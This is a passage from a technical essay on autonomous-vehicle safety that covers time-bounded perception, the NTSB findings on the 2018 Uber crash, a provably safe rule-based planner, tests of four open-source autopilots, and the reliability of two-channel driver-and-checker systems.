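Shoker and colleagues report no experiments, and their accuracy figures are only illustrative. They suggest that Sentinel, an earlier architecture that combines several uncertain predictions, might recognise an elephant with 60 per cent accuracy, while Savvy would recognise an obstructing object with 95 per cent. A broad category is plausibly easier to recognise than a narrow one, but a car that relied on this recognition alone could still miss one obstacle in twenty, which is far too many.

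### What "an object" is worth

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with an obstacle 60 metres ahead, and it can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop, so it can travel another 41.25 metres, or 2.75 seconds, before it must start slowing down. The sensors, networks and supervisor must finish their work, and the brakes must respond, within that time. If the brakes take half a second to respond, 2.25 seconds remain for the rest.

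If the car waits 3 seconds for its network to identify an elephant, it has only 15 metres left to brake and will hit the elephant at about 24 km/h, however accurate the identification is.

Now suppose that a faster setting reports "an object" after a tenth of a second. Ignoring the brakes' delay, the car can slow at a gentle 2 m/s² and stop about 2 metres short of the obstacle. The network can keep processing as the car slows. If it identifies the object as a heap of leaves after 2 seconds, the car has slowed only to about 40 km/h and can speed up again. The early answer replaces a possible emergency stop with mild braking, which is also less dangerous for a following car if the alarm is false.

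A vague answer is safest when it makes the car more cautious. If the answer is "an object", the car brakes, so a mistake usually just delays it a little. But at the next level of detail in Savvy's list, the car drives on if the object is flat, small or short, and a person lying in the road could fit that description. A partial answer that lets the car carry on therefore needs much stronger evidence than one that makes it slow down.

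When an obstacle is 60 metres away, the computing time of a single network hardly matters. *SPARK* (2026) reports that, in autonomous racing, processing data from a lidar (a laser scanner) that scans 20 times a second delays object detection by 60 to 90 milliseconds. That is about 3 per cent of the 2.75 seconds the car has before it must start braking. But if someone steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 83 milliseconds, so the network's answer is useful only if it arrives by then.

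### Networks that can answer sooner

Engineers can make a network's computing time adjustable in several ways. One is the early-exit network, which has extra outputs attached to intermediate layers. A network with 50 layers might produce a first answer after 15 layers and a better one after 30. If time runs out, the car uses the latest answer. The network can also stop before the deadline if an early answer seems certain enough.

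Other networks change their depth by skipping layers, or their width by using only some of the filters in each layer. Engineers can also shrink the input image. The computation in a typical image network grows with the number of pixels, so halving an image's height and width cuts it to about a quarter. Engineers have to train the network for each of these settings, because filters that work well together at full size may give poor results when some are missing or the image is smaller.

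*SPARK* gains speed because the only objects it has to detect on a racetrack are other racing cars, whose dimensions are known in advance. Savvy's "an object" simplifies the network's task differently, because it covers everything but requires no detail.

More computation usually improves accuracy. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) compares networks that find objects in lidar data, using the nuScenes collection of recorded street scenes. It scores them by mean average precision, which rises as a network finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections, up to a perfect score of 100.

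| Network | Computing time | Score | Score after a penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 34 ms | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| CenterPoint | 80 ms | 56.3 | 46.7 |
| TransFusion-L | 80 ms | 64.3 | 53.6 |

The penalty lowers the slower networks' scores by about 10 points each, but they still score higher than the fast one. The extra 46 milliseconds therefore seem worth waiting for unless the obstacle is very close. These are three separate networks, not three settings of one, and two of them differ by 8 points although they take the same time, so a network's design matters as well as its speed. All three ran on a powerful desktop graphics processor, and the delays would probably be longer on a car's computer.

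In the same comparison, giving a network more lidar points improved its ordinary score, but the added delay could outweigh the improvement.

A network can compensate for its delay, rather than shorten it, by predicting where objects will be when its output is ready. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this on the Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough for a vehicle. The network reaches about 80 per cent of the score it would get if its computation took no time. The method works with delays of different lengths, but its predictions can be wrong when a pedestrian stops or turns round.

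Savvy also has to know in advance how long each setting will take. Shoker and colleagues write that, in their experience, the computing time of trained networks is very predictable, which is reasonable for a network that does the same calculations for every image. But *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey, notes that detecting objects in three dimensions can take longer in some frames than in others, because the number of points to process depends on traffic and weather. Combining sensors adds delay too. Cameras typically supply 30 to 60 images a second and lidars only 10 to 20 scans, so the software may have to wait for matching data.

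The computation may therefore take longest in a crowded street, where a late answer is most dangerous. Savvy can use a learned model to predict computing times, but that model could be wrong there. The safety argument would have to depend on the timer and the fixed action, which must both work however wrong the prediction is.

### What delay does to a moving car

Weng and Yun (2026) point out in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network* that most networks with adjustable computing time have been judged by how well they detect objects, not by how well a car drives with them. They tested how well their own model drives in the CARLA simulator. The end-to-end model uses a single camera and accepts images at full size or at three-quarters of the original height and width, which leaves 56 per cent of the pixels. It uses the same filters for both sizes but stores separate constants for each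 size to keep the values in each layer within their usual range.

Weng and Yun added artificial delays between the camera image and the resulting command. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the model completed at least 92 per cent of its runs, and no version had collisions in more than 25 per cent of them. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, it completed at most 8 per cent, and at least 83 per cent included a collision.

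Longer stopping distances cannot account for such a sudden change, because at 15 m/s another 100 milliseconds of delay adds only 1.5 metres. Steering probably matters more. When the delay for full-size images rose from 100 to 150 milliseconds, the average number of lane crossings rose from about 10 to 67, although the number varied widely between runs. A car that steers based on an outdated position can overcorrect in one direction and then in the other. However, at delays of 100 milliseconds and above, the model also issued commands less often, and the tests do not separate the effect of this from that of the delay itself.

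A network that steers continuously may therefore need to respond in about a tenth of a second even on an empty road. Savvy's deadline for reacting to an obstacle is an additional requirement.

Weng and Yun then let the model change image size during the drive. It normally used small images, switched to full-size ones within 5 metres of a traffic light and switched back once it was more than 15 metres away. They wanted the model to take extra time only where small details matter.

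| Images | Delay | Runs with a collision | Red lights crossed, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| always small | 50 ms | 2 of 12 | 42 |
| always full size | 100 ms | 1 of 12 | 14 |
| switching | 50 or 100 ms | 0 of 12 | 15 |
| always small | 100 ms | 3 of 12 | 43 |
| always full size | 150 ms | 7 of 12 | 18 |
| switching | 100 or 150 ms | 0 of 12 | 17 |

Switching gave almost all the benefit of full-size images at red lights. It also avoided the many collisions that occurred when the model used full-size images with a constant delay of 150 milliseconds. The difference between no collisions and one or two in 12 runs could easily be due to chance.

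The simulator gave the model the exact locations of the traffic lights. Weng and Yun suggest that a map could do this in a real car, but a map can't show where an unexpected obstacle, such as an elephant, will be. Savvy would have to decide when to spend more time on such an obstacle.

Weng and Yun also describe an earlier system, D³, that comes closer to Savvy's plan. It sets deadlines for its modules according to the driving situation and changes which modules run, and its developers reported fewer collisions. D³ has to keep several separately trained networks in memory and switch between them, whereas Savvy would adjust a network while it runs. D³'s results support the general idea of situation-dependent deadlines, but its developers did not test Savvy's supervisor or fixed actions.

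### Whether the Uber car decided too late

Shoker and colleagues argue for Savvy on the grounds that learned systems in past crashes answered too late. They suspect that this happens because developers build AI systems to give a precise answer or none at all. Their clearest example is the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, where the system took 4.7 seconds after detecting the pedestrian to decide to brake, which they interpret as a late answer.

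That figure comes from times published in the *Preliminary Report* of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), revised the times to 5.6 and 1.2 seconds before impact, an interval of 4.4 seconds. It also explains what the software was doing during that interval.

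The car was travelling at about 70 km/h. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
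| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software produced a series of wrong answers rather than getting stuck on one slow calculation. It predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After each change, it treated the pedestrian as a new object, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

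The NTSB timeline contains several indeterminate classifications, although Shoker and colleagues write that none of the reports on their incidents mentions one. These are the entries marked "other", the software's label for an unknown object. More than 5 seconds before impact, the car therefore had the kind of vague answer that Savvy is meant to provide. But the software assumed that unknown objects were stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, when it should have treated them with the most caution.

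When the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had deliberately built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

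Braking limits made the situation worse. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the NTSB investigation, says the software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full permitted braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. If the car could not avoid a collision within those limits, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. In this case, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

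Under the same limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact to avoid the crash. At that point, the software was tracking the pedestrian as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. A faster network would not have helped if the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions.

Even a rule to brake for any object in the lane would have had less time to stop the car than the preliminary figures suggest. The woman was partly in the car's lane only 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in 21 metres. The rule would have prevented the crash only if the car had braked at full power and the brakes had responded within about a third of a second. With a slower response, the rule would still have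 made the impact considerably slower.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted it with a simple system of this kind, automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its system started braking about 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 cases, often because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that a standard car either missed a dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

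The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than slow computation or the changing labels. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake to soften an unavoidable impact. It also removed the one-second pause, quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could build up, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. When Uber ran the new software on the recorded sensor data, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This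 was Uber's own test, and it does not show how much each change contributed, because the new version included other changes too. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 40 km/h at that stage.

The crash supports one part of Savvy's reasoning, that a car should be able to respond to an obstacle before identifying it. But Savvy's timer would have helped only if the preliminary sensing module had raised the alarm while the pedestrian was still outside the car's lane. If the module reacted to every object beside the lane, the car would brake constantly in ordinary traffic. The module would have to detect that an object was moving towards the car's path, which requires a record of the object's earlier positions but not its classification. Shoker and colleagues identify the timing of these first alarms as the difficult part but do not specify how the module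 would determine when to raise them.

The project has since offered broader evidence for its diagnosis. *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles Architecture*, an undated project page from the designers' university, KAUST in Saudi Arabia, refers to an analysis of data from the US road safety regulator and says that a "significant percentage" of failures happened because AI systems did not deliver results in time. The page gives neither the percentage nor the method, and it describes building and evaluating Savvy as an aim. To support the claim, the analysis would need records of when each network started and finished its calculations. The times of the first detection and the braking decision are not enough, because the Uber crash would also look like a case of slow computation if judged by those times alone.

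## How a provable planner works with learned perception

Savvy, Simplex and the checkers described earlier all let a learned driver propose how the car should move. A stricter design uses learning only for perception and leaves every driving decision to explicit rules, which engineers try to prove safe. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* presents such a planner with a safety proof. The paper covers prediction, planning and control, and assumes a separate module has solved perception.

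### What the planner receives

Perception must give the planner a map of the surrounding roads and junctions, including signs, traffic lights, and the position and speed of every vehicle in view. A bend, a hedge or fog can hide part of the road, so the planner adds an imaginary vehicle wherever the view ends. If the view ends on the car's own route, the car must be able to stop before that point. If it ends on a road that joins or crosses the route, the planner assumes the imaginary vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. Because fog shortens the view, these rules make the car slow down without a separate rule for fog.

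The planner then sorts the scene into one of three configurations. In a road configuration, no junction is in view and the car only has to keep its distance from whatever is ahead. In a merging configuration, its route joins a road or lane whose traffic has priority. Overtaking counts as two merges, one into the next lane and one back. In a crossing configuration, the route passes through a junction that other vehicles use.

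In each case, the planner considers only the nearest vehicle ahead and the first one arriving on each road that meets the route, because every other vehicle is behind one of these. On a street with twenty cars, it may need to consider only three.

### Keeping room to stop

The central quantity is B(v), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v. At every moment, the rules reserve a stretch of road for the car, called its free space. If the free space has length f, the car must satisfy

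B(v) ≤ f

The free space ends at the nearest of several points. One is the position of the vehicle ahead, or of a sign or light where the car may have to stop. Another is B(V) ahead of the car, where V is the current speed limit. If a lower limit V₁ begins d metres ahead, another is d + B(V₁) ahead. Because B increases with speed, the condition that B(v) must not exceed the length of the free space covers speed limits as well as collisions. For example, B(v) ≤ B(V) only if v ≤ V.

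Suppose the limit is 100 km/h, a 50 km/h zone begins in 40 metres, the car must stop within 140 metres, and it brakes at 3.4 m/s². From 50 km/h it needs 28 metres to stop, so its free space is 40 + 28 = 68 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 41 metres to stop, which is within the free space. At 90 km/h it needs 92 metres, which is not. It could still stop within 140 metres, but it could not slow to 50 km/h before the new limit begins.

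The condition assumes that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly. At 20 m/s with braking of 6 m/s², the gap must be at least 33 metres before any allowance for delay. RSS required only 22 metres, including a half-second delay. The longer gap protects the car even if the vehicle ahead does stop instantly, but it reduces traffic flow, which is why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected this assumption.

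### Caution, then progress

The car merges and crosses in two phases. In the caution phase, it approaches the sign or light slowly enough to stop there. In the progress phase, it clears the zone as quickly as it can while keeping room to stop behind the next vehicle on its route. A clearance condition determines when the car may switch phases.

| Situation | The car may go when |
|---|---|
| merging or crossing at a yield sign | an arriving vehicle travelling at the speed limit would still have room to stop after the car has cleared the zone |
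| changing lanes | the vehicle behind in the new lane can stop in time, the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead there, and neither neighbour in its present lane is changing lanes |
| traffic light | the light is green, the car would enter before red and leave before the cross street gets green even if the light turned yellow now, and nothing is moving in the junction |
| all-way stop | the car has stopped, the junction is clear, and no waiting vehicle arrived earlier |

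For a yield sign, the condition in symbols is

V_a · t + B(V_a) ≤ d_a

Here d_a is the arriving vehicle's distance from the point where the routes meet, V_a is the speed limit on its road, and t is the time the car needs to clear the zone. The planner finds t by simulating the car's driving, cycle by cycle, assuming that the vehicle ahead stands still. If that vehicle moves on, the car can only arrive sooner than predicted.

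*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) calculates the distances needed to merge safely for Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu. Suppose the car approaches a main road at 5 m/s and is 6.1 metres from the merging point, exactly its stopping distance. The limit on the main road is 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s. If the car accelerates, it reaches the merging point in about 1.1 seconds, and an arriving vehicle can cover 24.6 metres in that time. With Apollo's braking, that vehicle needs another 59.5 metres to stop, so it must be at least 84.1 metres away when the car decides to go. The next vehicle ahead on the main road must also be at least 7.6 metres beyond the merging point, so that the car can stop behind it.

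If the arriving vehicle is 80 metres away, it would be only 55.4 metres away when the car merged. The car therefore has to wait, and it still has 6.1 metres to stop.

These conditions can keep a car waiting a very long time. If the yield sign stands 10 metres before the merging point, Apollo needs 3.7 seconds to cover that distance from a standstill, and the arriving vehicle must be about 142 metres away. On a bend where the car can see only 100 metres of the main road, the planner would always place an imaginary vehicle at 100 metres, and the car would never go. The rule for traffic lights has a similar problem. If the light is yellow for 3 seconds, all directions are red for 2 seconds, and the junction is 24 metres long, the car must be able to clear it in 5 seconds. From a standstill Apollo takes slightly longer, so the rule as written would keep it at the line through every green phase.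 Letting the car use the remaining green time, where it is known, would solve this.

### The contracts and the theorem

An earlier form of the method is easier to follow because it uses a central coordinator. Bozga and Sifakis (2022), in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*, let the coordinator assign a free space to every car at the start of each cycle. Cars and coordinator each have an assume-guarantee contract, a promise that holds as long as the other side keeps its own:

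- A car assumes that B(v) ≤ f. It guarantees that δ + B(v′) ≤ f, where δ is the distance it travels during the cycle and v′ is its speed at the end.
- The coordinator assumes that every car has stayed within its free space and that the unused parts do not overlap. It guarantees new free spaces that do not overlap either, each with a length f′ of at least f − δ.

Together, the two guarantees give B(v′) ≤ f − δ ≤ f′, which is the car's assumption at the start of the next cycle. Each contract thus restores the conditions for the other, so the argument can be repeated for any number of cycles.

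If a car can stop within its free space, it can always stay within that space by braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. After one second of braking it has covered 17.5 metres and slowed to 15 m/s, from which it needs another 22.5 metres, so the total is still 40. The car may keep its speed or accelerate only if the distance it would cover in the next second, plus the stopping distance from its new speed, fits within its free space.

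The 2024 method drops the coordinator. Each car works out its own free space from the traffic rules and what it can see. A state q of the whole traffic system is safe if every car satisfies B(v) ≤ f and every car that has begun to clear a junction or merging point satisfies the clearance condition for it. The theorem is

safe(q₀) ⟹ safe(qₙ) for every cycle n

If traffic starts in a safe state, it stays in one, with no collisions or violations of the modelled traffic rules, regardless of the number of vehicles or the layout of the road network.

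The proof first shows that in a safe state no two free spaces overlap. Suppose the free spaces of a merging car and an arriving car both contained the merging point. The merging car's space extends that far only if its clearance condition holds, which implies B(V_a) ≤ d_a. But the arriving car's free space is never longer than B(V_a), so it ends before the merging point, which contradicts the supposition. The other types of junction need similar arguments. At a traffic light, for example, two crossing cars could both have clearance only if neither of their lights was red.

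The second step shows that every car stays inside its own free space for one cycle, so no two cars can touch. The last step shows that the next state is also safe. It would be unsafe if a new vehicle appeared in front of a car that had no room to stop, but that vehicle would have to have entered the road without clearance, which the safe state rules out. Each free space therefore extends at least as far as before, the cars can still brake, and the same argument applies to the next cycle.

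The method is compositional because engineers prove one policy for each type of configuration, and the theorem extends the result to any journey made up of those types. The theorem does not show that the list of configurations is complete. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* treats completeness as a separate problem and argues for it by analysing the kinds of input a car can meet, but does not prove it.

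The theorem also does not guarantee that any vehicle reaches its destination. With additional contracts, Bozga and Sifakis prove that at least one vehicle in the system is always moving, but this does not rule out one car waiting at its yield sign forever.

### What has to be true on the road

The theorem's largest assumption is that perception has made no mistakes. Even if that holds, the model's only obstacles are vehicles and signals. Because it leaves out pedestrians and cyclists, the theorem in its present form does not cover the situation in which an automated car can do the most harm.

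Every driver also has to obey the rules, and the proof in fact assumes that every vehicle follows the same policies. If the arriving vehicle in the merging example is travelling at 100 km/h instead of 80, it covers about 31 metres while the car merges. That leaves 53 metres, but the vehicle would need 64 metres to stop, even braking at a steady 6 m/s².

Another problem arises when a driver cuts in, because a car at 20 m/s that needs 33 metres of room may suddenly have only 15. The traffic is then no longer in a safe state, and the method does not specify what to do next because the function that selects the car's speed is defined only for states in which the car has enough room. RSS prescribes a response to a gap that has become unsafe, and a practical version of this planner would need one too.

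The planner also needs accurate figures for the car's braking and acceleration. The proof treats stopping distance as a function of speed alone. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo stops from 20 m/s in 50 metres, and covers the last 20.4 of them after slowing to 15 m/s. But if it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres, because the brakes take time to build up force. A planner that looked up these distances could therefore violate B(v) ≤ f shortly after it started braking, even if it braked correctly. To prevent this, engineers would have to include the current braking force in the calculation. Only one of the four programs that Li and colleagues examined had braking distances that added up as the proof requires.

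The remaining conditions concern the road and the timing. Merging points and junctions must be far enough apart for the car to deal with one at a time, and speed limits must not rise on the approach to them. The control cycle must be short, at most about 200 milliseconds if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h and the car brakes at 3.4 m/s². The farthest point the car can see must never move back along the road. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* calls these assumptions mild, but city traffic constantly breaks some of them. For example, a lorry that pulls up beside the car can hide a side road that was visible a second earlier.

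The method has not yet been tested in traffic, real or simulated. The paper leaves simulation to future work, along with U-turns, parking and maps that represent road width.

### Tests of four open autopilots

Many existing systems already have the same broad structure, with neural networks for perception and prediction and more conventional software for planning and control. Li and colleagues used the theory to test four open-source programs: Apollo 8.0, Autoware, and the autopilots that come with the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The simulator passed the positions and speeds of all vehicles directly to the programs, so errors in recognising objects could not affect the results.

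Random traffic rarely produces the most difficult moments, so Li and colleagues calculated them. For merging and crossing, they placed the car exactly its stopping distance from the critical point, so that it was at the last place where it could still either stop or go. They calculated the smallest distances to the arriving vehicle and the vehicle ahead at which going would be safe. The test cases varied both distances between 0 and 320 metres in 40-metre steps, then in finer steps wherever a program switched from waiting to going. Starting speeds ranged from 0 to 20 m/s. In the traffic-light tests, the light turned yellow at the start. Because the calculation used each program's own braking and acceleration, a safe response was available in every case.

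Of 14,506 cases, 3,962 (27 per cent) revealed a defect.

| Autopilot | Cases | Accidents | Junction rules broken | Software failures | Road blocked | Cases with a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 4,654 | 23 | 517 | 667 | 212 | 30% |
| Autoware | 2,269 | 184 | 331 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| Carla | 3,294 | 395 | 348 | 0 | 0 | 23% |
| LGSVL | 4,289 | 803 | 482 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The junction rules forbid two vehicles from being in the critical zone at once. They also forbid a vehicle from entering the zone on red, stopping inside it, or still being there when a side road has green. Defects were most common at crossings with a yield sign, where they occurred in half of the cases, compared with 35 per cent at traffic lights, 21 per cent in lane changes and 17 per cent in merges.

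Most of the problems occurred near the point where a program switched from holding back to moving ahead. When Apollo was stopped at a merge, it stayed put if the arriving vehicle started 85 metres away and merged safely if that vehicle started 95 metres away. At 90 metres, with the road ahead clear for at least another 90 metres, Apollo waited until the other vehicle had reached the merging point and then drove into its side. Tests that varied the starting distance in steps of 40 metres could easily have missed this collision.

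Apollo's software failures all came from lane changes, mostly because the program could not find a feasible plan once it had started to change lanes. In other cases, it stopped between the lanes and blocked the vehicle behind. At yield signs, it often stopped inside the junction to wait for vehicles that were still far away. LGSVL's autopilot stopped in the junction in all 53 traffic-light cases, because it set off on green and then reacted to the yellow light too late to stop at the line.

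A result with no defects did not always mean good driving. Autoware had no defects in 381 lane-change cases because it never changed lanes. Carla's autopilot had none at traffic lights, but it always stopped when approaching at 10 m/s or more, even where it could have crossed safely.

Some of the behaviour was also inconsistent. At 15 m/s, Apollo generally merged when the arriving vehicle was 65 to 80 metres away, waited when it was 90 to 150 metres away, and merged again beyond about 160. This contradicts the assumption, which Li and colleagues had hoped would let them run fewer tests, that a program that handles a tight gap will also handle a wider one.

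The method deliberately searches for critical situations and adds more cases where behaviour changes, so these percentages are not accident rates for ordinary driving and are hard to compare across the four programs. Li and colleagues also had to turn off some of Apollo's and Autoware's parallel processing to get repeatable results, which may have changed how those two programs drove. Commercial systems may be much better. Li and colleagues reply that their findings match experience on real roads, but they did not test a commercial system.

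They also conclude that decisions should be left to conventional software and AI limited to perception. The tests support a narrower conclusion, that dividing a system into modules and writing the planner by hand did not make it trustworthy, since the programs failed even with perfect information about other vehicles. The tests included no end-to-end model, so they cannot show whether learned decisions would have been worse. They also did not include the provable planner. Its clearance conditions address the transition at which the four programs were weakest, so running it through the same 14,506 cases would be an obvious next step.

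### Gestures, roadworks and negotiation

A planner of this kind recognises stop and yield signs, traffic lights and speed limits. It does not recognise a police officer waving traffic through a red light, a row of cones directing cars across a solid line, or a driver in a narrow street flashing the headlights to let someone through. Engineers could add a rule for each case, but the list would keep growing, and recognising the situations would still require machine learning.

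The rules also work poorly in ordinary dense traffic, because the merging condition uses the main road's speed limit rather than the traffic's actual speed. In a queue moving at 3 m/s on an 80 km/h road, the car would still wait for a gap of 84 metres. If the planner used the arriving vehicle's actual speed and assumed that it could accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², the required distance would fall to about 11 metres. But the gaps in a queue may be only 5 metres, and then the car can merge only if someone lets it in. Human drivers handle this by edging forward and watching how the other driver reacts.

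Defenders of explicit planning can reply that a learned component may choose the goal while rules still limit the car's motion. The learned component would interpret the officer's gesture and propose crossing the junction, and the planner would decide when and how fast to cross. The planner could treat the junction as one with a yield sign, so that the car would go only if every arriving vehicle had room to stop. This would protect the car even if the officer had been waving at somebody else. The planner should not simply delete the red light from its map, because the proof relies on the lights to keep crossing vehicles apart. At roadworks, the learned component would propose a temporary lane, and the planner would keep the car slow enough to stop within the part of the lane that is visibly clear. In the queue, the learned component would predict which driver is likely to yield, and the car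 would edge forward only while it could still stop short of the other vehicle's path.

This arrangement requires a firm distinction between rules that learned components may override and rules that they may not. They may override lane markings and right of way, since people legitimately do so every day, but not the condition B(v) ≤ f.

SanDRA, the 2025 system described earlier in which a language model ranks driving actions and reachability analysis tests them, comes close to this design. On average, at least one of the model's three proposals passed in 99.8 per cent of cases, but the tests used only recorded movements of other vehicles and left out traffic rules. This suggests that a language model can usually supply a goal that passes rule-based checks. *Mosaic* (2026) gives some evidence about collisions. Adding a rule-based check to its two planners reduced at-fault collisions from 40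 to 16 without reducing progress. However, its learned component proposes complete paths, so it leaves less of the driving to rules.

Neither system has been shown to handle an officer's gestures or negotiating passage in a narrow street. The planner would also have to report to the learned component why it refused a goal. Otherwise, the learned component might never plan a way around the problem, as happened in the *Synergistic Simplex* experiments.

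When a learned component chooses goals, perception also has more to interpret correctly. The original planner needs positions, speeds and signals, which engineers can compare with measurements. Engineers have no such measurement for whether an officer's raised hand means "stop" or "wait, then go", and misreading it changes which rules the planner applies.

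## Perception errors that defeat both parts

Every check covered so far relies on perception for its description of the road. If that description is wrong, a correct rule gives a wrong answer, and a second component that uses the same description will usually make the same mistake.

### One pedestrian missing from the list

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. The perception network fails to detect her, so the object list contains only a lorry 150 metres away. The learned driver reads the list and proposes keeping the same speed.

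The checker tests this proposal against the same list. The gap to the lorry is ample under the RSS formula. Reachability analysis shows that the car's path avoids everywhere the lorry could be. A barrier function with a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives a margin of 150 − 21 = 129 metres. All three methods accept the proposal, and their calculations are correct.

The fallback controller never takes over, because the decision module also measures the distance to the lorry. After 1.4 seconds, the car is 21 metres from the pedestrian and passes the last point at which it could stop. It hits her 1.5 seconds later at full speed. If some other fault had triggered a stop in the lane, she might have escaped by luck. But a fallback controller that steers towards the roadside plans its path around the objects in the list, so it could steer into someone missing from the list.

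Late detection is almost as bad. If the pedestrian enters the list when she is 12 metres away, the car travels 7 metres before its brakes respond and hits her at about 40 km/h.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tabulates four fatal crashes for which investigators published reports. In three of them, the system failed to detect a lorry, a white trailer or a roadside crash cushion. In the fourth, the 2018 Uber crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues conclude that missed obstacles are the most common fault in such crashes. However, four cases is a small sample, and the table describes how each system responded, which is not necessarily what caused the crash.

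### The arithmetic of two channels

Reliability engineers call the driver and its checker two channels. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned driver proposes something unsafe once in 10,000 hours (10⁻⁴ times an hour) and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 unsafe proposals. If the two fail independently, an unsafe proposal gets through 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or once in 10 million hours.

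Now suppose that 5 per cent of the unsafe proposals come from perception errors that also blind the checker. These all get through, adding 0.05 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The other 95 per cent add about 10⁻⁷. The total is about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, or once in roughly 200,000 hours, about fifty times the first result.

A better checker would barely lower the total failure rate. If it missed only 1 in 10,000 of the unsafe proposals that don't come from shared errors, the total would fall from 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour. With the original checker, reducing the proportion of unsafe proposals caused by shared errors from 5 to 1 per cent would lower the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. To reach the 10⁻⁸ failures an hour that Sifakis calls for, fewer than 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals could come from shared errors, even if the checker caught all the others.

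Channels can fail together even if different teams build them and they share no parts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that some situations are hard for any design. If one channel fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

For example, suppose that 1 per cent of scenes are hard. Each of two channels misses 9 per cent of obstacles in hard scenes and 0.01 per cent in easy ones, which is about 1 in 1,000 overall. Multiplying the overall rates suggests that both channels miss one obstacle in a million. But in hard scenes both miss 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 per cent, and this alone comes to 81 in a million. The correct formula for the probability that both fail is

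p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of failure in a particular situation. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both channels.

Engineers rarely know the covariance. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise developers not to assume independence and to estimate the correlation from experimental data where possible. At the rates above, developers would need a million hours of ordinary driving to collect 100 unsafe proposals, and only about five of those would be shared errors. Running both channels on labelled recordings and counting the obstacles that both miss is much faster, but the recordings must include enough hard scenes.

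### When multiplication is allowed

Littlewood and Rushby identify a special case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that a system's two channels fail independently. They started from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The second channel is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail critically, however long it operates.

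Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

This works because whether the simple channel has a design fault doesn't depend on the demand. A failure of the complex channel suggests that the current demand is hard, but it doesn't change whether the simple channel has a fault.

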